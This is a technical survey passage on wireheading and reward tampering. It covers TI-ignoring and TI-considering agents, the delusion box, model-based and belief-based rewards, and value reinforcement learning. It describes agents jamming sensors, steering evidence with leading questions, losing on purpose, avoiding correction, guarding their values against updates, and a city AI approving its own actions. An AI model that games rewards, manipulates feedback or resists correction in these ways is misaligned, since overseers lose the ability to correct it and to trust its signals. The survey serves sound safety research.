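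These experiments changed the agent's actions, never its reward function, and the two kinds of change are less closely linked than they appear. Everitt and colleagues suggest only that Q-learning "may be naturally TI-ignoring". Current-reward-function optimisation makes the agent score futures with its current reward function, while ignoring time-inconsistency makes it plan as if later changes to that function won't affect its behaviour. Q-learning provides only the second. An ordinary Q-learner learns from the rewards it receives, so on the board with the weight tiles it would still learn to flip them. The convergence proofs also cover only algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, whereas large systems use neural networks to approximate these values.

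### Two value functions and a switch

To get both parts in one agent, a designer has to separate what the agent learns about the world from what it currently counts as reward. Everitt and colleagues tried this in 2019 on the gridworld where their standard agent quickly learned to tamper. The reward rule is written on the board in words the agent can push, a mechanic borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The rule initially rewards diamonds, as the user wants, but there are more rocks than diamonds. An agent therefore gets the most reward by first pushing the reward word to make the rule reward rocks, then collecting them.

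The alternative agent learned two value functions, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds. It maximises the diamond value function while the words on the board reward diamonds, and switches to the rock one if it accidentally pushes the reward word. This non-tampering agent gathered more diamonds than the standard one.

The result supports current-reward-function optimisation but does little to distinguish its two variants. The board starts with the right rule and has no user to correct a wrong one, so a TI-considering agent would also have left the words alone. The two value functions can produce either variant, depending on how they learn. If the diamond function estimates what the agent could collect by pursuing diamonds throughout, the agent is TI-ignoring. If it learns from what happened after an accidental switch, the agent finds out that switching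 leads to fewer diamonds and starts to avoid it, as a TI-considering agent would.

The method also requires that the reward function have very few possible forms. Two value functions are enough if the agent only has to pursue rocks or diamonds, but a reward function learned from human feedback can change in countless ways, and nobody can train a value function for each in advance. Everitt and colleagues expected most algorithms that plan with a world model to be fairly easy to convert, and algorithms without one to be harder.

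### Unprepared for correction

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function cannot prepare for them. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch calls such an agent dynamically inconsistent because it plans for future opportunities that it predictably won't take. A commenter on that post gives an example in which the agent sends two messages, each either A or B. Its reward function gives 10 for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB. Between the messages, a program that the agent cannot stop swaps the values of AA and AB.

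A TI-ignoring agent sends A, expecting to send A again and score 10. After the swap it prefers B, so it ends with AB, which is worth −1 by its original reward function. A TI-considering agent anticipates this and opens with B, which leads to BB and a score of 1. If the swap is sabotage, the TI-considering agent scores 2 points more. If the swap is a correction by the principal, AB is worth 10 by the corrected function, and the TI-considering agent has given up 9 points to keep its later self from getting what the principal wants.

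Ignoring changes to the reward function does more damage when actions are hard to undo. The agent on the board can push objects but cannot pull them, so a rock pushed into a corner stays there. If the goal area lay in a corner, a TI-ignoring agent with the wrong weights would push a rock in even if the user were two steps away and about to correct the weights. The correction would change the agent's aims, but the agent could not then get the rock out.

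In an earlier version of their analysis, Everitt and colleagues distinguish weak from strong corrigibility. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to preserve the user's ability to update it, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user may later object to. A TI-ignoring agent is only weakly corrigible. It won't cut the channel to escape an update, but it won't repair it either, and it may break it if the cable is in the way. It could also build a helper agent for part of its task and give the helper no way to be corrected, because its plans ignore future changes to the reward function.

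Planned interruptions raise the same difficulty. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that its operators switch off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The operators would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that assumes no further interruptions has no reason to do so. Orseau and Armstrong leave this case open and suspect that it may need a completely different solution.

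### Paying an agent to change its values

Because the TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function, a stranger can corrupt it, just as its principal can correct it. Suppose the weights on the board are right, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and the agent has time to deliver one object, which will be scored for ten steps. A stranger offers to put an extra diamond in the goal area for a single step, worth one point, if the agent lets the stranger reverse its weights. The agent expects 10 points if it refuses. If it accepts, it expects to deliver its diamond anyway and collect 11, so it accepts. Once the weights are reversed, the agent is rewarded for rocks and delivers one. By the original weights, the rock scores −10 and the extra diamond +1, for a total of −9.

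Any positive number of points would have been enough for the TI-ignoring agent to accept. A TI-considering agent would refuse, because accepting scores −9 and refusing scores 10, and it would need more than 20 points to accept. Warning the TI-ignoring agent would not help, because its objective scores plans as if the weights never change, even when the agent knows they will.

The proof that the agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function doesn't rule this out. If the stranger gives the point on seeing the new weights, the weights are no longer private and changing them becomes a goal. If the stranger gives the point for stepping on a tile that happens to reverse the weights, both assumptions hold. The agent then aims only for the point and ignores the reversal, which is a side effect. The whisky bottle is a version of this offer without a stranger, since it gives the agent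 a small reward now and makes it a worse agent afterwards.

Protection therefore has to come from outside the agent's motives. Orseau and Armstrong make the same point about interruptions, which they say should work only in the ways the designers specify, such as through a digitally signed message. That brings back some of the dependence on locks and encryption that changing the agent's objective was supposed to reduce.

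The simpleton gambit is an older thought experiment, which Heinisch attributes to Orseau and Ring's 2011 work on self-modifying agents. An agent receives maximal utility if it agrees to become a simpleton that takes the same default action forever. Heinisch considers how three agents would respond. An agent that maximises the utility it will experience at each step accepts if the gain from permanent maximal utility outweighs what it gives up now. An agent that judges everything by the utility function it will have at the end always accepts. To the TI-ignoring agent, the two futures look almost the same except for what its utility function will then be, so its choice depends on whether its present utility function gives weight to that difference.

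The TI-ignoring agent is thus less tempted by the gambit than by the stranger's diamond, because the diamond has value under its current reward function, while the gambit offers utility only under the replacement function. But it has no reason to turn the gambit down either, because it doesn't foresee the simpleton's behaviour. Even the smallest additional reward under its current function would lead it to accept.

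A commenter on Heinisch's post proposed a fourth agent, which is effectively the TI-considering agent. It refuses the simpleton gambit because it predicts that, as a simpleton, it would do badly by its current preferences.

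## Utility computed on the agent's model of the world

Under current-reward-function optimisation, an agent gains nothing by rewriting a working reward function, but it can still gain by tampering with the function's inputs. The formula, R(Sₜ; Θₖ), assumes that the reward function takes the state of the world as its input, whereas a real one takes an observation that the agent may be able to corrupt.

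### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models the extreme form of this problem. It splits the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box that every observation passes through on its way to the agent. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary move in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. The program receives the true observation and outputs whatever the agent wrote it to output. At the start, the box passes every observation on unchanged.

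Suppose reward is part of what the agent observes and lies between 0 and 1 at each step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone.

- Using the box is worth at least P × 1, because a working box can output a reward of 1 at every step.
- Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. This is generous to honesty, since it grants the agent full reward in every world without a box.

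The agent therefore does better by using the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will do so once it is more than about 91% sure. An agent can become that sure by exploring. Ring and Orseau add that the design of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent it from using the box either.

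They compare four agents that differ in what they score:

| Agent | What raises its score | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward it observes | yes | the box can show a reward of 1 for ever |
| Goal-seeking | observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | yes | the box can show the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | predicting its next observation | yes | the box can show a sequence with no surprises |
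| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out possible environments | not consistently | a program it wrote itself teaches it nothing about the inner environment |

The goal-seeking agent needs very little confidence in the box to use it. Its score halves with each step of delay, so if the honest route takes ten steps and the fake one takes three, it will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

The reward-seeking agent uses the box without having to blind itself, since it can overwrite the reward and let the rest of the observation through. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do have to blind themselves, and they use the box anyway. Ring and Orseau also consider a simplified model where the environment can alter the agent's code. They argue that the best reward-seeking agent, with its reward already fixed at the maximum, acts exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code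 intact. They support most of these results with arguments that fall short of full proofs.

### From observations to a model

The three agents that cheat are scored only on what they observe. In 2012, Hibbard proposed scoring what the agent believes about the world instead. He illustrates this with his own dogs. He cares whether they are well, and because they are out of sight and silent, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs, so it does nothing to satisfy that concern.

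His agent computes utility in two steps.

1. **Infer a model.** From the history h of its actions and observations, the agent finds the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|). The first factor is the probability that q would have produced those observations in response to those actions. The second favours short programs, since |q| is the program's length. For example, a program that ignores the agent's actions and outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.
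2. **Compute utility on the model's internal states.** Besides its outputs, the program has hidden variables, and many histories z of those variables may fit what the agent saw. The utility of h is Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over z. Each hidden history counts in proportion to its probability.

The calculation must include the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the agent programs the box to show a chess win, a good model attributes the displayed win to the box, and the probability of a real win is unchanged. A utility function of observations alone cannot distinguish the displayed win from a real one.

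The agent has no model to score when it starts, so Hibbard gives it a training period in which a separate utility function rewards learning. The agent then switches to the utility function its designer intended.

### Guessing a hidden variable

His first example is a world of three true-or-false variables, s, r and v, which change together at every step:

- s becomes "exactly one of r and v was true" with probability 0.99, and the opposite with probability 0.01;
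- r takes the previous value of s;
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent observes s and v but never r. One of its actions, a delusion box, replaces both observations with values the agent chooses. The agent also makes a guess at every step. The designer doesn't know the world's variables in advance, so the utility function identifies r by description, as the variable the agent doesn't observe. Utility is 1 if the guess equals that variable and 0 otherwise.

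During training, the pair (s, v) usually runs through a cycle of seven steps. In each cycle, (true, false) occurs twice, followed once by (false, false) and once by (true, true), so the next pair must depend on something the current one doesn't show. The agent also finds that if it overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway. The world's state must have kept changing in the meantime, so the model has to store the world's variables separately from the observations. Hibbard wrote a small program to try all 1,458 candidates for the shortest kind of rule, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

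After training, the description matches r in the learned model, and the agent has to decide whether to overwrite its observations. In a later version of the example, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) says that the agent will estimate r correctly in 99% of steps if it keeps watching and in 50% if it doesn't. Under the rules as written, an agent that always watches can do slightly better than 99% and be right in every step, because r copies the s that the agent saw one step earlier.

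The fall to 0.5 is gradual because an agent that stops watching can still run its model forward from the last true observation. Each step brings a 1% chance that s has taken the unexpected value, so the agent's chance of guessing r correctly is about 95% ten steps after that observation, 66% after a hundred and 55% after two hundred. Even one step without watching lowers expected utility at the next step by 0.01. Fake observations don't change the value of r in the agent's model, so it gains nothing from them and leaves its sensors alone.

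In that example the target was invisible, so a fake observation could not have looked like success. In the second example it could, because the agent has to predict the next value of a variable that it can see. The world redraws this variable at random every fourth step and otherwise leaves it unchanged. An agent that watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average score is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If its utility depended on the observation, it could use the box to overwrite each observation to match its last guess and score 1 every time. Because its utility depends on the variable in its model of the world, it gets no credit for the match, and keeping the box on would lower its average score to 0.5.

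### Where the argument gives way

Hibbard describes his demonstration as two examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents, and it can fail in at least three places.

In the examples, delusion adds nothing to the agent's score and deprives it of information. That loss matters only if the world is partly unpredictable. If the 0.99 were 1, an agent that had learned the rules could predict r forever without looking, and would score 1 with its sensors on or off. It would have no motive to delude itself, but a small advantage, such as the power saved by switching off a camera, would make it stop looking. In his book, Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. That guarantees that observation has some value, but the value may be small. In the first example, the agent would accept a blind step in return for any gain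 above 0.01.

The designer's description can also fail to match the learned model. The description in the example would fail in a world with no unobserved variable, or with two. Hibbard gives the more realistic example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must then find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If it can't, it fails, or it keeps exploring to look for a match. Hibbard concedes that the method cannot work in arbitrary environments but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that fit. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, are less confident. They note that a good utility function may be very hard to write by hand when the agent's model is a neural network whose internal states its designers cannot interpret.

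A false match between the description and the agent's model may do more harm than no match. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but observes that an inaccurate one causes much simpler failures than self-delusion. If he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. That example fits errors the agent meets by accident, but an agent that maximises utility looks for states that score high, and some may score high only because of an error in the match.

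The third weakness remains even if the model is accurate and the match is right. Everitt and Hutter write the state of the world as a pair (i, d), where i is the inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and d is the condition of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on i, the value of an action is Σ P(i | action) × u(i). This sum doesn't include d, so the agent has no reason to alter its sensors.

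Scoring states of the world instead of observations is not enough to prevent tampering, because the sensors are part of the world and a utility function can depend on them. Everitt and Hutter construct one that takes the reward the agent ought to get for the inner state and then applies whatever distortion the sensors introduce. This utility is highest when the sensors are stuck at 1, so the agent would break its own reward sensor even if it saw the world accurately. The designer therefore also has to keep the condition of the sensors out of the score. For example, the score can depend on whether the king is in checkmate, but not on whether the scoreboard shows a win.

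The condition need not hold exactly. If tampering with the sensors can change the utility of a state by at most ε, it can change the value of any action by at most ε, so the incentive to tamper stays small. Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard considers his utility functions different in spirit from their inner-state ones, though they think a similar argument against self-delusion applies to both.

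### Rewards that read the agent's beliefs

Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea in 2021 to agents that learn a world model to predict the observations each plan would lead to. The model compresses everything the agent has done and seen into a belief state Bₜ, which may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. A belief-based reward function takes Bₜ instead of the latest observation, so an observation affects the reward only by changing what the agent believes.

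This makes utility depend on how the model encodes its beliefs. In their example, one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the diamond is in the goal area in state 1, and the reward is the first number minus the second. Under the first model, being 90% sure the diamond is in place earns 0.8. If further training turns the first model into the second, with no change to the reward function or the world outside the agent, the same belief earns −0.8 and the agent begins to push the diamond out.

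Retraining can therefore cause time-inconsistency just as a change of reward function can, and the two kinds of agent respond in their usual ways. The TI-considering agent foresees that a later self with a different model may pursue something else. In the diagram, its reason to interfere runs along the path

A₁ → model at step 2 → A₂ → B₃ → R₃,

where the agent at step 1 computes both B₃ and R₃ with its own model. It may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model.

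This is another form of the frozen values problem, because an agent that protects its model keeps its old mistakes about the world as well as its old aims. The benefit of a better model is unlikely to outweigh the agent's motive to protect its current one, because the agent has trouble seeing that benefit. Hibbard notes that an agent cannot use its present model to forecast that another model would predict better. It can only find this out by testing models against its past observations, so designers have to build in the updating. But updating the model also changes the utility function computed on it. In his book, Hibbard warns that an agent might therefore remove the updating, much as a TI-considering agent may stop itself from learning a better reward function.

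The agent can accept a new model if the reward function changes to match. In the example, the agent would lose nothing from the new encoding if someone also rewrote the reward as the second number minus the first. To rely on this, the agent has to account for changes to its reward function as well as to its model.

The TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model will guide all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided that:

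- the reward function stays fixed;
- the model is private, as the reward settings had to be;
- the agent also plans as if its later selves will not use later models as evidence about the world.

The agent does not resist retraining, but it also does nothing to prevent a harmful change of encoding. Someone has to check after every round of training that the reward function still reads the belief states correctly, and an agent that learns continuously needs constant checking. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent can be TI-considering about its model but not its reward function, or the reverse. A designer could therefore build an agent that guards its model against accidental changes of encoding but lets the principal correct its reward function.

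### Fake diamonds on the lens

To illustrate input tampering, Everitt and colleagues change the rocks-and-diamonds board. The agent now sees only the four tiles to its upper right, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two tiles that corrupt the view replace the reward weights on the board. Stepping on one adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

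The board has one real diamond, and an honest agent can push it into the goal area in two moves. A standard agent with enough time gets more reward by stepping on the fake-diamond tile until its view is full of diamonds and then going to the goal area. Current-reward-function optimisation would not prevent this, because the agent's original reward function already counts the fakes.

Belief-based rewards can remove the agent's incentive to cover the lens with a picture of a diamond, because of how the model learns. The lens starts clean, so the model can learn where the real diamond is. The agent may later cover the lens, but it can also clear it again and bring the real diamond back into view. Training the model to predict future observations therefore encourages it to keep track of the real diamond while the lens is covered. A reward function that reads the diamond's position from the belief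 state gives no reward for a picture on the lens.

If the pictures could never come off, then once they covered the whole view, no later observation would depend on the real diamond, and training would no longer push the model to track it. More generally, a belief state cannot contain information that was missing from the agent's actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when its beliefs make it clear that the task is done. This gives the agent a reason to collect evidence, for example by clearing the lens and looking at the goal area, but it works only where such evidence exists.

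The reward function must also interpret the belief states correctly. If it misreads some of them, the agent may learn to enter those states, which is ordinary reward gaming carried out through the agent's own beliefs. Everitt and colleagues argue that when an agent has no motive to tamper with its model, the relation between states of the world and belief states stays stable, so the belief states are interpretable "at least in principle". That may be enough for a list of two probabilities, but for a large neural network, the difficulty that Everitt and Hutter raised about opaque models remains.

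### Scoring the whole history

A history-based reward function depends only on the full record of the agent's actions and observations, not on its internal states. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the task, a history-based reward function exists that avoids input tampering. It rewards the agent only while the record matches that rule. On the board with the fake diamonds, it would reward an agent that takes one step up and one step right, which pushes the diamond into the goal area, and then stops.

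The proof is sound but has little practical use, because a designer who already knows the right moves could program them directly. A useful reward function has to detect a finished task however the agent completed it. For the board, a designer might write a reward function that ignores any diamond that appears just after the agent steps on the fake-diamond tile. But the designer would then need to know about that tile's effect and about every other way of corrupting the view.

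A belief-based reward function can use what the agent has learned about its sensors, and a more capable agent has probably learned more. A history-based reward function can capture any task that a belief-based one can, because a belief state is a summary of the history. The belief state is shorter, though, and contains all the information the agent uses to plan. Everitt and colleagues leave open which kind is easier to design or train, and suggest that the best reward functions may use both beliefs and history.

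Neither kind prevents the agent from replacing the reward function, because the original function cannot punish the agent once another has taken its place. The remedy for input tampering therefore has to be combined with a remedy for reward function tampering. In one such combination, a TI-ignoring agent at step k chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R(Bₜ; Θₖ), summed over t = k+1, …, m,

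and forecasts each belief state Bₜ with the predictive model it has at step k. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, such an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with either the reward function or its input. They reach this conclusion by reasoning from the diagrams, and they name experiments in settings where tampering is possible as an important next step.

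## Value reinforcement learning

A reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input is hard to write when the task is vague, such as making people happy. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning to avoid this problem. The principal gives rewards as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent doesn't try to collect them. It treats each reward as evidence about a true utility function that it doesn't know, and tries to bring about states where this function has a high value.

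A doctor likewise treats a thermometer reading as evidence about the patient, and cooling the thermometer would not cure a fever. But an agent that learns what is good from evidence can still gain by tampering, because some evidence would make its task easier. Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take.

### Two sets of beliefs

In the model, the agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. The principal looks at the state and issues a reward equal to its true utility for that state. The reward passes through a sensor, and the agent observes the sensor's output, r. The agent's action may have altered the sensor, so s includes the sensor's condition. If the sensor works, r is the reward the principal issued, but if the agent has jammed the sensor at 1, r is 1 regardless of that reward.

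The agent has two probability distributions:

- B predicts what will happen. B(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r|s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s. If the sensor is jammed at 1 in state s, B(1|s) is 1.
- C describes what might be valuable. C(u) is the probability that the candidate u is the true utility function. Each candidate assigns one utility to each state, so C also implies a probability for each reward: C(r|s) is the total probability of the candidates with u(s) = r.

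When the agent observes r in state s, it rejects every candidate that would have given a different reward and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. The result is C(u|s,r). The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) × B(r|s) × C(u|s,r) × u(s), summed over s, r and u.

The agent predicts the state and the reward, works out what it would then believe about the true utility function, and scores the state by those later beliefs.

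### Choosing convenient evidence

Without a constraint, this agent is no better than a reward maximiser. After it observes r in state s, the only candidate utility functions left are those with u(s) = r. Their average value for s is r, so the formula reduces to V(a) = Σ B(s|a) × B(r|s) × r, which is the expected observed reward.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that can receive rewards of −1, 0 or +1. It has two candidate utility functions and chooses between keeping the position level and losing. It can also set its reward sensor however it likes.

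| Candidate | Probability | Level position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, losing is bad (the true function) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂, losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

Honest play keeps the position level, which both candidates value at 0. Losing with a working sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. But if the agent loses and jams the sensor at +1, it will certainly observe +1. Since u₁ would have given −1, the agent rejects it and is left with u₂, which makes the loss worth 1. The agent therefore loses on purpose, steering the evidence towards the less likely candidate because that one is easier to satisfy.

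Everitt and Hutter expect the same problem in agents that infer values from a person's behaviour or ask for advice. The manipulation can be milder than jamming a sensor. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) imagine a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a leading question that will almost certainly get the answer "paperclips".

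### The consistency constraint

The remedy uses the fact that B takes account of a jammed sensor and C does not. The agent may take an action only if, in every state s that the action could lead to,

B(r|s) = C(r|s) for every reward r.

The agent then chooses the action with the highest V(a) among those that pass. The constraint assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor works, and that at least one action passes. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or find the part of the agent's model that records the sensor's condition.

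In the chess example, C assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of +1 after a loss. In a level position, it assigns probability 1 to a reward of 0. The table compares these probabilities with B's predictions.

| Sensor | B after a loss | Passes? | B in a level position | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | yes | 0, 1, 0 | yes |
| Jammed at +1 | 0, 0, 1 | no | 0, 0, 1 | no |
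| Jammed at 0 | 0, 1, 0 | no | 0, 1, 0 | yes |
| Reverses the sign | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | no | 0, 1, 0 | yes |

Everitt and Hutter write that the last two settings pass whichever position the agent chooses, but by their definition these settings pass only in the level position. This error doesn't change the agent's choice, because losing with the sensor jammed at +1 fails.

The proof that the constraint works takes two steps. Write [u(s) = r] for 1 if candidate u gives reward r in state s, and 0 if it doesn't. For an action that passes, the agent's expected later belief in u is

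Σ B(r|s) × C(u|s,r) = Σ C(r|s) × C(u) × [u(s) = r] / C(r|s) = C(u) × Σ [u(s) = r] = C(u),

with each sum taken over r. The first equality replaces B(r|s) with C(r|s), as the constraint allows, and the last holds because u gives exactly one reward in each state. Putting this into the value formula leaves

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over s and u.

The value of an action no longer depends on the observed reward, so the agent can't raise that value by changing what the sensor reports. In the chess example, losing on purpose is now worth −1/3 and a level position is worth 0, so the agent tries not to lose.

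The agent can still learn. If it lost with a working sensor, a reward of −1 would raise its belief in u₁ from 2/3 to 1, and a reward of +1 would lower it to 0. Its expected belief is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, the same as before. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing the milk should change your opinion about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

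### Why the agent scores plans by its later beliefs

The reduced formula contains only the agent's present beliefs C(u), so an agent choosing a single action could maximise it directly. Over several steps, however, an agent that never updated C would learn nothing about what the principal wants. An agent that did update C would maximise a different utility function at each step, and by the logic of goal preservation it would try to avoid learning.

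*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives an example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, of an agent that chooses not to learn what is right. The agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its present beliefs. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. These outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5 by its present beliefs, an average of 1, so it doesn't ask.

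If an agent scores each outcome by the beliefs it will hold when that outcome occurs, it values the cake at 1 and the deaths at 3. Asking is worth 2 on average, so it asks.

Taking future feedback into account has another advantage. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report describes an agent that has worked out that people object to stealing, although the component that learns its reward function has not yet received that feedback. If the agent plans with its present reward function, it may steal until people correct it, but it may never start if it takes the coming feedback into account.

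But scoring by later beliefs also lets an agent steer the evidence. Suppose Armstrong's agent knows that the programmers would answer "cake". Asking would then yield one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question. If cakes were the easier option, it would try hard to get the programmers to say "cake".

### Conservation of expected beliefs

Armstrong's remedy is a principle he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each candidate utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now. Bayesian reasoners already treat facts this way. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will convince you of something, you should believe it today. An agent that knows the programmers would say "cake" should therefore already value cake, and it would gain nothing by not asking. London and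 Mohseni use a related condition for agents that refine their values. Such an agent must not expect refinement to make an option look better or worse than it does now.

Armstrong imposes the principle on the agent's beliefs, whereas Everitt and Hutter use it to filter the agent's actions. They prove that every action that passes their constraint also conserves expected beliefs.

Armstrong found that the simplest form of the principle is too weak. Suppose the agent knows that it can make three of the easy option but only one of the hard option, and that it will learn which is which before it acts. If it doesn't ask which option is moral, it expects to score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asked, it would be told that the hard option is moral, make one, and score 1, so again it avoids asking. Yet its expected belief that cake is moral is 0.5 either way, because cake is as likely to be the hard option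 as the easy one. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact, such as that cake is easy. He adds that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the stronger condition may be too strong to be useful. Everitt and Hutter's version is also stronger than the simple one, since it must hold separately in every state the action could lead to.

Even then, conserving expected beliefs doesn't guarantee honest evidence. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) lists things an agent that learns from people's answers could do without biasing its expected beliefs. It could ask people casually or emphatically, but it could also build a robot that rewires them at random to answer one way or the other, or one that works out what they would say and rewires them to say the opposite.

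The chess agent could be in a similar position to the last robot. If it gave u₁ and u₂ a probability of 1/2 each, −1 and +1 would be equally likely after a loss, with or without a sensor that reverses the sign, so the constraint would allow the reversal. The principal's −1 would then reach the agent as +1 and make it certain that losing is good. However, the agent would have no motive to reverse the sign, because losing and holding the position would both be worth 0 to it beforehand.

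### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five ordinary situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. The sensor could work normally, reverse the sign of the reward, always report −3 or always report +3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions, with simpler ones more probable. Each agent took a single action, choosing which state to be in.

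The standard agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported +3. The constrained agent first inferred C to high precision from the predictions of B, using two states known to have a working sensor. It then chose among the actions that passed the constraint. Under most settings, only states with a working sensor passed. Even the sign-reversing sensor usually failed the constraint, because the candidates were not equally probable.

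The experiment confirms that the calculation works when a computer can list every state, every way of tampering and every candidate. It provides little evidence about an agent that has to learn its world model, because the designers supplied B and each agent could reach any state at will.

### What the guarantee depends on

The designer needs a C that agrees with B whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter suggest running or simulating the agent in situations where the sensor is certain to work, recording the rewards B predicts, and solving for the probabilities C must assign to the candidates. In the chess example, one loss with a working sensor is enough. B would predict −1 with probability 2/3, and only u₁ gives −1 there, so C(u₁) must be 2/3. A level position would not help determine C, because both candidates give 0.

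Each such state yields at most one equation per reward level, so the designer needs at least as many states as the number of candidates divided by the number of reward levels. With seven levels, ten candidates require two states, and a million would require more than 140,000, each with a sensor that someone has verified. A designer could instead start from C and build B to match, but that requires a model of how every state distorts the reward. With such a model, the agent could maximise the reward the principal issued, before any distortion, and would not need the constraint.

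If no choice of probabilities reproduces B's predictions exactly, B and C will disagree even where the sensor works, and the constraint will forbid honest actions. It would also normally forbid an action with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the sensor, because B and C have to agree in every state the action could lead to. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could be required only on average over states, and how well the result holds under approximation, but they don't answer either question.

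The constraint also permits some tampering. In the level position, the chess agent may jam its sensor at 0, since both candidate utility functions predict a reward of 0 anyway. It gains nothing by doing so, and Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent damages its sensor only on purpose, arguing that tampering usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent with no incentive would not make. They acknowledge that this doesn't protect the agent from somebody else who tampers with the sensor. The choice of candidates also matters, since utility functions that endorse delusion fit every reward the agent observes, whether or not the sensor works.

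### More than one step

The 2016 theorem covers one action and one reward, so the agent never acts on what it learns. The problem extends to longer tasks. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives conditions under which, over many steps, manipulating the measurement beats doing the task, and reports that language models do manipulate it when their own evaluations determine their reward.

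Everitt and Hutter extended the remedy to many steps in their 2018 report. The agent now has a world model and a separate reward predictor, which learns from human feedback. To evaluate a plan, the agent simulates the future and the feedback it would receive, updates the predictor with that feedback, and scores the simulated future with the updated predictor.

A naive predictor takes all feedback at face value, which gives the agent an incentive to tamper. In one example, the true reward is always below 1/2, but the agent can insert feedback that gives a reward of 1 to whatever it has just done. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest behaviour is worth at most 5 and tampering is worth 10. In another example, an AI governs a city by collecting residents' preferences through a website. It discovers that it can submit preferences itself and begins to approve all its own actions, including the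 submission of these preferences.

Their corruption test permits a plan only if, for every candidate reward function, the agent's expectation of the predictor's later belief equals the predictor's present belief. The city AI's plan to flood the website would fail, because it would predictably push the predictor towards reward functions that favour the AI's own choices. An agent that uses one set of Bayesian beliefs for both the world and the reward function always passes, since it can't expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction.

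Everitt and Hutter prove that neither kind of agent has a direct incentive to corrupt the feedback, meaning that the agent is indifferent between two plans that lead to the same actions and observations, with the same probabilities, but to different feedback. They call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because honest feedback would normally help the agent choose better actions. The theorem does not remove indirect incentives. An agent may corrupt the feedback while following a plan it prefers for other reasons, and the corrupted feedback may then encourage it to repeat the plan. If the feedback is just a reward number, the predictor cannot distinguish a good situation from one in which the number is wrong. The report contains no experiments, and its first page refers readers to the later work on reward tampering that replaced it.

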